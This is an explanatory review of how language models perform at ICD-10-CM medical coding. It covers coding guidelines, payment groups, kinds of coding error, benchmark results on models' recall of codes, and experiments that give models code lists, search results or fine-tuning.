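# Language models in medical coding: invented codes and missing laboratory and vital-sign data

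## Diagnosis coding, and where invented codes and missing measurements enter

Medical coding means turning a patient's record into standard codes. When a patient leaves an American hospital, a trained coder reads what the doctors, nurses and laboratories recorded during the stay and assigns a code to each reportable diagnosis. The hospital puts these codes on the bill it sends to Medicare or another insurer, and health agencies use them to count diseases. The codes come from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases.

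A language model can draft such codes from a patient's notes in seconds, and hospitals increasingly use models this way. Research repeatedly finds two weaknesses. A model may output a code that does not exist or that the record does not support. It also usually works from the written notes alone, without the laboratory results and vital signs (such as temperature, breathing rate and oxygen saturation) that a human coder can look up. Whether either weakness changes the codes a hospital finally reports depends on how coding works, especially on the rules for using laboratory values, which are more restrictive than most people would guess.

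### The levels of a code

ICD-10-CM codes are arranged in a tree. Veroscribe's *N17 ICD-10-CM Code*, a lookup page for the current list, places N17.9, unspecified acute kidney failure, in chapter 14, diseases of the genitourinary system (N00-N99). Within that chapter, the code belongs to section N17-N19 (acute kidney failure and chronic kidney disease) and category N17 (acute kidney failure). The character after the point distinguishes the category's five codes, which HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM reference* lists as N17.0 (with tubular necrosis), N17.1 (with acute cortical necrosis), N17.2 (with medullary necrosis), N17.8 (other forms) and N17.9 (unspecified).

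Only codes with no further subdivisions may go on a bill. N17 looks like a code, but it is a heading, and a hospital cannot report it. *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) sets out this rule. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (the agency that runs Medicare) and the National Center for Health Statistics issue the guidelines, and federal law requires coders to follow them. The current edition took effect on October 1, 2026. Codes have three to seven characters, and a code that needs a seventh is invalid without it. The guidelines give the example of S72.141D, a displaced intertrochanteric fracture of the right femur (a break near the top of the thigh bone). The final D marks a later visit for a closed fracture that is healing normally, and S72.141 cannot be reported without a seventh character.

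Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* gives the 2027 total as 74,879 codes, after 190 additions and 30 deletions. One of the deleted codes is Z68.1, for a low body mass index. Murphy notes in *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)* that two more specific codes have replaced it. A model that learned the list from older text may still produce Z68.1, which became invalid in October 2026.

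### From the record to the final code set

A coder starts by reading the whole record. Kim and Ganapathi (2021), in *Read, Attend, and Code*, write that coders typically get through 2.5 charts an hour for hospital stays, because they have to review earlier diagnoses, laboratory results, radiology results and notes by several clinicians.

Suppose one of those notes contains the words "acute kidney injury". Under Section I.B.1 of the guidelines, the coder first finds the term in the Alphabetic Index, which lists conditions by name with a code beside each, and then verifies that code in the Tabular List, the full tree of codes with its instructions. The second step is needed because the index does not always give the complete code and leaves out many of the instructions. For this patient, the Tabular List confirms that N17.9 covers the doctor's term "injury", although the code's title uses the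 word "failure". AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Acute kidney failure, unspecified N17.9* reproduces the entry, which includes nontraumatic acute kidney injury. The entry also excludes kidney failure after trauma, which has its own code, T79.5, and instructs the coder to add a code for the underlying condition.

Next the coder decides which diagnoses to code. The principal diagnosis is the condition found, after study, to be chiefly responsible for the admission. Under section III, other diagnoses qualify if they affected the patient's care by requiring evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing or monitoring. An old ankle fracture in a pneumonia patient's history usually doesn't qualify. If the record is unclear or contradicts itself, the coder sends the clinician a question, called a provider query, and waits for the answer before finalizing the codes.

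A language model asked to list the codes for a discharge summary (the narrative a clinician writes at the end of the stay) does not look them up unless someone has connected it to the index and the list. Otherwise, it generates each code character by character from patterns in its training text, without checking the result against the 74,879 codes that exist, so it can invent codes.

### What the codes decide

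Medicare pays for most hospital stays by assigning each one to a Medicare Severity Diagnosis Related Group (MS-DRG). HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers, counts 768 groups for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. According to CMS, the group depends on the principal diagnosis, certain secondary diagnoses, procedures, age, sex and discharge status. The secondary diagnoses that affect the group are those listed as complications or comorbidities (CCs) or major complications or comorbidities (MCCs). Under CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026), a patient with simple pneumonia goes into group 193 with an MCC, 194 with a CC but no MCC, and 195 with neither. Additional CCs do not change the group. CMS also does not count a CC or MCC when it accompanies certain principal diagnoses.

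Most of a patient's codes don't change the payment group, but one or two can. RapidClaims' *N17.9 Acute kidney failure, unspecified*, a lookup page for fiscal 2026, lists the code as a CC. RapidClaims' *N17.1 Acute kidney failure with acute cortical necrosis* lists that code as an MCC. N17.9 seems to have remained a CC in fiscal 2027. *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026), a fact sheet from the American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA), the coders' professional body, lists only housing codes among those that lost CC status. A one-character error can therefore move a pneumonia patient from the middle payment group to the top one.

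### Four errors and how studies score them

An *invented code* is one that does not exist in the code set, such as N17.3. This is the easiest error to catch, because a computer can compare any output with the current published list. The bare heading N17 and the retired code Z68.1 fail the same check.

A *wrong valid code* is a real code that means something other than the condition in the record. When Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to act as a clinical coder in *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models* (2023), it returned C63.2 with the description "malignant neoplasm of left testis". C63.2 is the code for cancer of the scrotum. Checking that the code is on the list of valid codes would miss this error, so someone has to compare the code's official title with the record, or at least with the model's description.

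An *unsupported code* is a real code for a condition that the record does not establish. For example, if the notes give a hemoglobin of 10 g/dL but no clinician mentions anemia, a model that outputs D64.9 (anemia, unspecified) has made a coding error, even though its medical inference may well be right. In another of their GPT-4 set-ups, Boyle and colleagues found an error that can be recognized without medical judgment. The model gave one patient the codes for mononucleosis both with and without complications.

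An *omitted code* is one that the record supports but the model does not assign. For example, if the discharge summary lists hyperlipidemia and the patient took a statin throughout the stay, a model that does not assign E78.5 has omitted a code.

Researchers score a model by comparing its output with reference codes, which are either the codes the hospital billed or codes that coders assigned for the study. The following made-up pneumonia case includes all four errors.

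| In the record | Reference code | Model's code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | J18.9 | J18.9 | right |
| High blood pressure | I10 | I10 | right |
| Former smoker | Z87.891 | Z87.891 | right |
| Acute kidney injury | N17.9 | N17.3 | invented |
| Type 2 diabetes | E11.9 | E10.9 (type 1) | wrong valid |
| Hyperlipidemia | E78.5 | none | omitted |
| Hemoglobin 10, no diagnosis | none | D64.9 (anemia) | unsupported |
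| Sodium 131, no diagnosis | none | E87.1 (hyponatremia) | unsupported |

The model assigned seven codes and got three right, so its *precision* is 3/7, or 0.43. The reference set has six codes, so its *recall* is 3/6, or 0.50. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 6/13, or 0.46. Micro-F1 pools the counts over all patients and all codes before calculating the score, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores of the individual codes, so a rare disease counts as much as high blood pressure. Boyle and colleagues tested GPT-4 with the simple clinical-coder instruction on 250 case notes translated from Spanish and measured a micro precision of 0.161 and a micro recall of 0.242, which gives a micro-F1 of 0.193.

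These measures do not distinguish between kinds of error. N17.3 and E10.9 lower the model's score equally, because each is one wrong output and each leaves one reference code unfound. In a hospital, software can reject N17.3 automatically because the code does not exist, but E10.9 is a valid code and may stay on the patient's record as a diagnosis of type 1 diabetes.

The F1 score doesn't track payment either. Hyponatremia is a CC, so the unsupported E87.1 would put this patient in group 194, the same group as the correct N17.9, and the model would get the payment group right by accident.

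### What the rules let a laboratory value do

Under section I.A.19 of the guidelines, a diagnosis code is based on the provider's statement that the patient has the condition. "Provider" means the physician or other qualified practitioner who is legally accountable for the diagnosis. The statement is sufficient, so the coder does not reassess whether the patient meets the clinical criteria, for example by checking kidney measurements before coding a kidney diagnosis.

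Section III.B covers the opposite situation, a striking result that no one has interpreted. In an inpatient record, coders do not code abnormal laboratory, X-ray or pathology findings unless the provider indicates their clinical significance. A raised creatinine by itself yields no code at all. It can prompt a question, though. If a result lies outside the normal range and the provider has ordered more tests or prescribed treatment, the coder may ask whether the finding belongs among the diagnoses. (Outpatient coding is looser here: when a physician has interpreted a test and the final report is available, coders may code a confirmed diagnosis from that interpretation.)

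Section I.B.14 makes a few exceptions to the rule that documentation must come from the provider. Coders may take ten items from other clinicians' notes:

- body mass index
- the depth of non-pressure ulcers
- the stage of pressure ulcers
- the coma scale
- the NIH stroke scale
- social circumstances such as homelessness
- the side of the body affected
- blood alcohol level
- underimmunization
- the intent behind a firearm injury

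Creatinine, temperature and oxygen saturation are not among them. Even for the ten, the exception covers only the measurement. A dietitian's note can supply a body mass index of 41, but the provider must document the obesity diagnosis.

Inpatient coders code an uncertain diagnosis as if it were established if the provider still describes it at discharge with a term such as "probable", "suspected" or "likely". Section II.H sets out this rule for the principal diagnosis and section III.C for other diagnoses. A condition suspected earlier in the stay but no longer in the notes by discharge does not qualify. Outpatient coders follow section IV.H and code only what is certain, such as the symptom or the abnormal test result. Some diseases are exceptions to the inpatient rule. For HIV, coders code only confirmed cases, but the provider's statement is sufficient confirmation without a laboratory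 report.

A measurement thus reaches an inpatient diagnosis code through the provider, usually by way of a provider query. The standard description of these queries is *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), by the coders' association AHIMA and the Association of Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists (ACDIS), whose members check records for gaps during or soon after a hospital stay. A query must present the relevant evidence and its location in the record, without steering the clinician toward an answer or mentioning payment. The writer must also report the evidence without interpreting it, giving a heart rate of 120 as 120 rather than "tachycardia" and a hemoglobin of 10 as 10 rather than "anemia".

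Measurements can also be used to check diagnoses that the provider has already documented, which AHIMA and ACDIS call clinical validation. In their sample query, the notes mention acute respiratory failure several times, but the patient breathes 12 times a minute without visible effort and has normal or near-normal blood gases on room air. The query lists these findings and offers the provider three answers: the diagnosis is ruled out, it is confirmed (with the type and further evidence), or there is some other explanation.

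Clinical validation fits poorly with section I.A.19, which lets the coder assign the code based on the doctor's statement alone. Insurers can ask for more. L.A. Care, a health plan in Los Angeles, accepts N17.9 only if a physician has documented the diagnosis and the patient meets the plan's criteria for acute kidney failure, such as a sufficient rise in creatinine.

### One patient, four records

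Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so its level rises when they work poorly. CCO, a coding-education company, summarizes the usual thresholds, which come from a 2012 guideline by the international group Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes. A patient has acute kidney injury if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, if it reaches at least 1.5 times the baseline within seven days, or if urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least six hours.

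A hypothetical patient is in hospital with pneumonia and has no other condition that counts as a CC. Her creatinine on admission is 0.9 mg/dL. In one version, it reaches 1.9 two days later, a rise of 1.0 to about 2.1 times the admission value, which is well past both creatinine thresholds. In the other, it rises only to 1.0 and meets neither threshold. In either case, the doctor's notes may or may not name acute kidney injury.

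| | Notes name acute kidney injury | Notes do not name it |
|---|---|---|
| **Creatinine 0.9 to 1.9** | Coder assigns N17.9, and the values support it | No code yet; coder queries the provider |
| **Creatinine 0.9 to 1.0** | Coder may assign N17.9, but it fails clinical validation without other evidence; coder queries the provider | Nothing to code and nothing to ask |

When a rise in creatinine supports a diagnosis of kidney injury in the notes, the coder assigns N17.9 and the stay moves from group 195 to 194.

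When creatinine rises and the notes don't name a diagnosis, section III.B of the ICD-10-CM guidelines applies. If the doctor wrote only "creatinine up, giving fluids", the coder may not assign N17.9, the code for acute kidney injury, however obvious the diagnosis looks. She can send a query that gives both creatinine values with their dates, points to the order for fluids and asks which condition the doctor was treating. The query may list acute kidney injury among the possible answers, next to an open option, but AHIMA and ACDIS rules don't allow a yes-or-no question to introduce an undocumented diagnosis. If the doctor answers "acute kidney injury", the coder adds N17.9. If the doctor never answers, the code is left out, and the hospital reports the patient as less complex and less expensive to treat than they were.

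If the notes diagnose acute kidney injury but the creatinine barely changes, the coder first checks for other evidence. Urine output might meet the threshold, or the patient's baseline might be lower than it appears. If a clinic measured a creatinine of 0.5 the week before, for example, then 0.9 on admission was already 1.8 times the patient's normal level. AHIMA and ACDIS expressly allow a query about acute kidney injury to use an earlier creatinine as the baseline. If the coder finds no supporting evidence, she sends a validation query. Without one, the hospital may bill N17.9 in full accordance with section I.A.19 and later have the insurer refuse the higher payment.

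A language model given only the notes, without the laboratory table, cannot tell the two rows of the table apart. If the notes name acute kidney injury, the model has the same reason to output N17.9 whether creatinine reached 1.9 or 1.0. If the notes do not name it, the model has no reason to output the code in either case. Judged strictly by the coding rules, it makes no error in any of the four records, but it misses two queries, one that would have added a real diagnosis and one that would have tested a doubtful one.

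Discharge summaries often quote a few laboratory values, and a model that reads "creatinine peaked at 1.9" has the number it needs to query the doctor about kidney injury. The doctor's answer counts toward the codes once it is part of the permanent record, even if the doctor doesn't repeat it in the discharge summary. The billed codes may then include N17.9 (acute kidney failure, unspecified) while the summary never mentions the kidneys. A study that gives a model only the summary will count the missing code as the model's error, even though the model could not have found it in the text.

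Giving the model the laboratory values does not by itself prevent unsupported codes either. If a model receives the 1.9, finds no diagnosis in the notes and outputs N17.9, it has very likely described the patient correctly, but the code is still unsupported. It should instead draft a query to the doctor. AHIMA and ACDIS hold queries written by language models to the same standard as any others, and they hold the hospital's own staff responsible for every query that reaches a clinician.

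## Tests of whether models know the codes from memory

A language model that cannot look up codes writes them from memory, as it writes words. A slightly wrong word rarely matters in ordinary prose, but a code with one wrong character refers to a different disease or does not exist.

Several groups have measured how well models remember the codes, without using any patient information. They give a model the official description of a code and ask for the code, or give it the code and ask for the description. Models from 2023 and 2024 did badly. The closest thing to a repeat on a 2026 model found good recall of the codes that occur in hospital data but poor recall across the full list.

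### Why models invent codes

Parts of an ICD-10-CM code follow rules. In most injury codes, for example, a final A marks the initial encounter. Other parts are arbitrary, such as the T58 that stands for the toxic effect of carbon monoxide, and a model can only know them from memory. When Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, asked GPT-4 what T58.93XA stands for, it answered "Toxic effect of chlorine gas, assault, initial encounter". It got the assault and the initial encounter right but the gas wrong.

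Language models get some arbitrary facts wrong for statistical reasons. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a model whose probabilities fit its training text well will make up such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in that text, even if the text contains no mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Both results concern a model before any later training to reduce such errors, and the 2023 proof gives no reason to expect errors on facts that occur repeatedly. The US government publishes the ICD-10-CM list and many lookup sites copy it, so most codes probably occur more than once in a model's training text. Applying these results to diagnosis codes is therefore conjecture.

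The cleanest direct evidence that exposure to a code helps models recall it comes from other code systems. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the identifiers of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 9.3%. The strongest predictors of success were how often the identifier appeared in the literature and how often curators had used the term to describe a disease. For terms that curators had never used, the success rate was 0.3%.

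*Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (2024) reports that GPT-4 recalled protein accession numbers better when they were common in the literature, but gave the right gene symbol for 95% of protein names, however rare the symbol was. Gene symbols are often abbreviations of the protein's name, so a model can work many of them out. It can't do this for accession numbers, and most of an ICD code is more like an accession number than a gene symbol.

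Tokenization is the other common explanation for models' poor recall of codes. A model writes in tokens, chunks of text chosen because they are common in text generally, and the breaks between them may not fall where one level of a code ends and the next begins. *Representation Learning of Structured Data for Medical Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of a made-up code, AC310, which might be split into AC and 310, or into AC, 3 and 10. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, attribute part of the poor recall they measured to tokenization, but they did not test the idea. Hier and colleagues found one hint in its favor. Phenotype identifiers that begin with 000 were easier to recall, perhaps because the models split them consistently, though the same effect was negligible in the Gene Ontology. The explanation is plausible for ICD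 codes but remains unproven.

A model that remembers a code's category but not its exact ending can invent a code, because only some endings are valid. For example, N17.2 exists but N17.3 does not. When GPT-4 got an ICD-10-CM code wrong in Soroush and colleagues' test, the longest run of correct characters was three or more in 86% of cases, and errors were most likely after the third character.

Yearly revisions to the codes, such as the one that deleted Z68.1, must cause some errors too. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026), a benchmark built partly on hospital records, had to exclude every admission with a code that the 2018 or 2019 updates added, deleted or revised. Nobody seems to have measured what share of models' mistakes are out-of-date codes.

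### The Mount Sinai benchmark

Soroush and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, collected every distinct code that appeared in the group's records over twelve months. They found 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes, 7,697 codes from the older ICD-9-CM list and 3,673 CPT codes (the American codes for procedures), more than 27,000 in all. In December 2023 they gave each model the official description of each code and asked for the code. The models had no code list, search tool or clinical notes.

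| Exact match | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

No model recalled even half of the codes in any system. For billing, though, it matters what the wrong answers were. The paper counts 18.5% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes as fabricated, and it is easy to misread that figure as a share of all answers. Converted to shares of all 15,950 answers, the results look like this:

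| ICD-10-CM answers | Right | Wrong but billable | Real but not billable | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 45% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18% | 59% | 8% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro | 5% | 48% | 12% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 34% | 35% | 30% |

The "not billable" column consists of headings such as N17. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) counts 97,584 entries in the fiscal 2025 table, of which 74,260 are billable. Software that compares each output with the billing list would have rejected about a fifth of GPT-4's answers, counting nonexistent codes and headings together. It would have accepted the 45% that were billable codes for something else. Even in this test, which was designed around recall, valid but wrong codes were nearly four times as common as invented ones, although invented codes get most of the attention.

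These percentages also give every code equal weight, although the median ICD-10-CM code in the sample appeared nine times in the year and the most common appeared 140,560 times. To account for this, Soroush and colleagues drew 200 ICD-10-CM codes in proportion to how often hospitals used them. GPT-4 got 75.5% of these exactly right and invented about seven codes, or 3.5% of its answers.

A smaller test by the same group the year before supports the same conclusion. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Generating International Classification of Diseases Billing Codes*, drew 100 codes at random from the complete official list, including codes that few hospitals ever need. GPT-4 got 13% right, and 20% of its answers were codes that do not exist. Its rate of invented codes was 20% across the whole list, 12% for codes that one hospital group had used at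 least once, and under 4% when codes were weighted by use. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 test used an earlier GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website, with ten descriptions in each prompt. Still, the trend fits the view that models recall common codes and guess at rare ones.

For ICD-10-CM, code length correlated with accuracy more strongly than code frequency did. This may be because a longer code has more characters to get wrong, and longer codes also tend to be rarer.

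### Naming codes and spotting fakes

Lee and Lindsey, at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the test in the opposite direction, giving eight models lists of codes and asking for the names. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Gemini, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two medical models, Meditron and Medllama2.

Five of the eight models named every ICD chapter correctly from its code range, but the models did worse on individual codes. They did clearly better when the codes came in order from one chapter than when they were drawn at random from the whole list, which suggests that they were using the neighboring codes as clues. GPT-4 scored best. Lee and Lindsey measured how similar each answer was to the official name instead of counting exact matches, so their scores are not directly comparable with the Mount Sinai percentages.

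In a further test, the lists included fake codes, made for instance by changing the last character of a real code, and the models were told to name only the real ones. Seven of the eight models gave a name for every fake, while GPT-4 left out 36% of them. When told to pick out the fakes, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 found 45%, and no other model found more than 27%. If this holds generally, asking a model to check its own codes is a poor safeguard, and looking them up in the published list is a much better one.

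However, the test is weak. Nearly all the scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the test probably used only eleven fake codes. The paper's examples also raise doubts about the answer key. A sample prompt presents A12.01 and A12.02 as real codes, although ICD-10-CM has no category A12. The paper also lists W56.01, "struck by sea lion", as a rare code that models consistently got wrong, but W56.01 is the code for a dolphin bite. These errors may be only in the write-up. The general finding that these models would readily describe nonexistent codes is believable, but the percentages deserve little weight.

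### Five classifications in Udine

A larger and more careful study came out in 2026. Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, tested eight open models at the University of Udine in Italy, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, on five classifications. They asked for codes from descriptions and descriptions from codes, with four styles of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B was the best at producing codes in every classification. Its best results were:

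| Classification | Covers | Entries | Correct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | diseases | 12,542 | 31.9% |
| ATC | medicines | 6,799 | 28.0% |
| ICF | disability and functioning | 1,374 | 6.3% |
| Gene Ontology | gene functions | 42,271 | 5.8% |
| ICD-11 | diseases, newest edition | 30,966 | 0.3% |

The ICD-10 in this table is the World Health Organization's version, which is much shorter than the American one, so the 31.9% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 33.9% at Mount Sinai. Medical training did not make up for a model's small size. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, reached 7.2% on ICD-10, against 19.5% for Mistral Small, a general model of about the same size. More elaborate prompts helped some models and hurt others.

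The near-total failure on ICD-11 is expected if recall depends on exposure, since that edition is recent and little text uses its codes. But Lunardi and colleagues also found that how often a code occurs in practice only weakly predicted whether a model knew it, which is hard to reconcile with the Mount Sinai result. One possible explanation is that both groups' frequency measures are proxies. Recall should depend on how often a code appears next to its name in the training text, and nobody outside the companies that train these models can count that.

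Llama 3.1 70B produced the exact official description for 2,131 ICD-10 codes, but it could not produce 1,189 of those codes when given the description. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail when asked what B is. If so, a model does not store the list as a table that it can search by either code or description.

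In 290 of 320 combinations of model, prompt, task and classification, wrong answers were significantly closer to the correct code in the hierarchy than random picks would be. Lunardi and colleagues counted nonexistent, malformed, and real but incorrect codes together, so their study does not give a separate rate for invented codes.

### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the Mount Sinai benchmark on a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute is a side test in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper about questions to clinicians. Cohen, Shah and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the official 2025 descriptions of one to five ICD-10-CM codes, joined together, and asked for the codes. Because the input stated each diagnosis word for word, faulty recall was almost the only possible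 source of error.

The model's micro-F1 was 43.8 out of 100 on 880 cases drawn from the full list, and 81.1 on 714 cases drawn only from codes that occur in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from one Boston hospital. GPT-4 scored 13% on the full list in 2023. Even allowing for the different scoring, 43.8 is a large improvement, but it is still less than half the maximum score. A method that looked up the descriptions in an index scored 69.8 and 93.1 on the same two sets.

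Cohen and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong codes were nonexistent. They describe the errors as "close-but-wrong" and give the example of M54.50 where the reference had M54.5. The example shows how code revisions complicate these tests. In October 2021, ICD-10-CM replaced M54.5 (low back pain) with three codes, including M54.50, so M54.5 is no longer valid.

A study of another code system suggests that recent models still invent codes. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 assigned German procedure codes to reports of brain tumor operations. It produced about 19 nonexistent codes per 100 reports, but far fewer when given extra context. Similarly, *Large language models as medical code selectors* put search results in the prompt and found almost no invented codes from most of the 33 models it tested.

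### From descriptions to patients

All the recall tests give the model a description, such as "acute kidney failure, unspecified", and ask only for its code, N17.9. In a hospital, the harder task is to determine first whether a doctor diagnosed kidney injury or the record contains only a rising creatinine. Because the prompt names every condition, recall tests cannot show whether a model would assign codes the record doesn't support or omit codes it should assign. A model with perfect recall could still assign unsupported codes, and a model that scored 34%, as GPT-4 did, might code well if it could consult the list of codes.

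*Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*, a study at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, used a test more like practice. In late 2024, Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues wrote 200 fictitious emergency department cases and asked Meditron3-70B, an open model adapted to medicine, for codes from ICD-10 and SNOMED CT, a large international vocabulary for clinical records. Two physicians and three nurses rated the answers on a five-point scale. They gave 4 or 5 points to 86% of answers for awareness of the context and 76% for understanding the question, but to only 2% for the relevance and completeness of the codes.

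The study's design cannot show that poor memory for codes caused that gap. The cases described patients before admission, when the diagnosis is often still uncertain, and the raters scored general impressions without a set of reference codes. A low mark could mean that the model invented a code, recalled the wrong one, left one out or misjudged the patient's condition.

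## Experiments that give models the code list, search tools or a restricted output

Human coders look codes up rather than relying on memory, and researchers have tried several ways of giving language models similar help. A model can choose from a short list of candidate codes, be trained on the whole code list, review another system's suggestions, work down the code hierarchy, or search the official references.

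In the simplest method, software compares each of the model's outputs with the published code list and deletes any code that is not on it. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes such a system and proves that it can never assign a nonexistent code, because every code that passes the check is on the list. This guarantee holds however badly the model performs, but it does not cover valid codes for conditions that the patient does not have. According to the paper, no automated system fully eliminates those errors.

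Deleting invented codes can also leave a diagnosis uncoded. If a model writes the invented code N17.3 for a patient with acute kidney injury, the filter removes it and leaves the patient with no kidney code.

### Candidate codes in the prompt

A program can search an index of codes and descriptions for the closest matches to a diagnosis and put them in the prompt, so the model only has to choose among them. Kwan (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Good Medical Coders, If Provided with Tools*, tested this on 100 diagnosis descriptions. GPT-3.5 got all 100 codes right when given 15 candidates for each, compared with 6 when it worked from memory. The test was very easy, though. The examples Kwan prints are official code descriptions, and Kwan built the index from the official list, so the search only had to find a near-identical sentence.

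In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 33 models coded 437 expressions that people had typed into a Brazilian search engine for the International Classification of Primary Care, a list of about 1,300 categories for general practice. The prompt contained between 10 and 200 search results and told the model to pick one code or leave the answer blank. Most models invented almost no codes. The researchers suspect that the search results are the reason, but they did not test this.

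The search also accounted for most of the accuracy. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.43 without search results and between 0.70 and 0.74 with them. A program that always took the first search result, without using a language model, scored 0.80. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.87.

For 49% of the wrong codes, the search results included a suitable code but the model picked another. For 35%, the expression was too vague for any code, but the model chose one anyway. For the remaining 16%, the search missed the right code and the model chose a wrong one instead of leaving the answer blank. Models rarely abstained, and some assigned codes even to unintelligible text.

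Giving a model a longer code list does not necessarily improve its results. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* compared five set-ups on the same 100 reports and counted a report as correct only if all its procedure codes were correct. It uses "hallucinations" for both nonexistent codes and real codes that GPT-5 matched to the wrong content.

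| Material given to GPT-5 | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| The 662-page official catalogue | 44 | 51 |
| Detailed rules for the commonest codes | 79 | 8 |
| Example phrases with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

Providing the catalogue halved the hallucinations but did not increase the number of reports coded correctly. Guidance on when each code applies did increase it. Averaged over the five set-ups, GPT-5 produced about 19 nonexistent codes and 16 misused real codes per 100 reports, so checking only whether codes exist would have missed nearly half of the hallucinations. The rules and examples covered one type of operation at one hospital, and the examples came from 50 earlier reports by the same department. Writing equivalent guidance for every diagnosis in ICD-10-CM would take far more work.

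The whole code list can fit in the prompt when the task covers only a small part of ICD-10-CM. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026) covers categories R00 to R09, which include symptoms such as cough, chest pain and abnormal heartbeat. On 93 notes, Llama 3.3 70B scored an F1 of 0.41 with plain instructions. The score rose to 0.70 when the prompt added the codes and their definitions, but the code list may not explain the whole gain, because the same prompt also added an instruction to ignore symptoms the patient denied. Telling the model not to assume anything raised the score to 0.74. Splitting the task into an extraction step and a coding step, then deleting outputs that contained words such as "possible" or "implied", raised it to 0.89.

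Even when given the code list, the model over-interpreted measurements. For example, it coded a normal heart rate of 90 as tachycardia. Bai and colleagues therefore set the extraction step to skip examination findings that contained numbers. Even so, the most frequent errors on 500 new notes were inferences, particularly of high or low blood pressure from the readings alone. On these notes, Llama's micro-F1 was 0.69 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 0.87.

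Those scores count only the first three characters of each code. In one note, Llama coded premature heartbeats as R00.1, which means an abnormally slow heartbeat, and the scoring accepted it because R00 was the right category. This kind of error is hard to detect because the model chose a valid code from the supplied list.

### Training on the code list

Another approach is to improve the model's memory by fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a specific task. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on all 74,260 pairs of ICD-10-CM codes and descriptions. The share of official descriptions for which GPT-4o mini produced the right code rose from 3.35% to 97.48%. For three small Llama models, it rose from under 1% to almost 99%. The test reused the training pairs, so it measured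 memorization of the list, which was the goal.

That knowledge did not transfer to real discharge summaries, where none of the Llama models matched more than 0.01% of codes after this training. Llama 3.1 8B had matched 2.36% before it, so learning the list apparently made the model worse at coding these summaries.

A second round of training added abbreviations, misspellings, reworded diagnoses and 10,000 discharge summaries. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, then got the first-listed code right in 69.2% of 2,211 summaries and the right category in 87.2%. These summaries all came from admissions mainly for circulatory disease, and the study scored only the top four codes in each, so the result shows little about the many secondary diagnoses listed after those.

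Nonexistent codes became rarer with training, but Hou and colleagues found other errors among 535 wrong codes from 200 cases. In 42%, nothing in the summary supported the code, as with a tobacco dependence code for a patient whose notes never mentioned smoking. In another 38%, the summary described symptoms but lacked the measurements needed for a diagnosis. In 12%, the model broke a coding rule, for example by coding hypertension and chronic kidney disease separately when a combined code exists. In the remaining 8%, it misread the summary, for example by coding a past cervical cancer as current.

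The unsupported codes may come partly from the training data. MIMIC-IV pairs codes from the full record with only the discharge summary, so a model trained on it learns to output some codes for which it sees no evidence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, tried to avoid this by training mostly on short passages that each support one code. They used 200,000 passages and 248 complete documents. Their model, built on Llama 3 8B, reached a micro-F1 of 57.2 out of 100 on expert-annotated hospital notes. The same base model scored 47.0 after training on about 120,000 complete documents.

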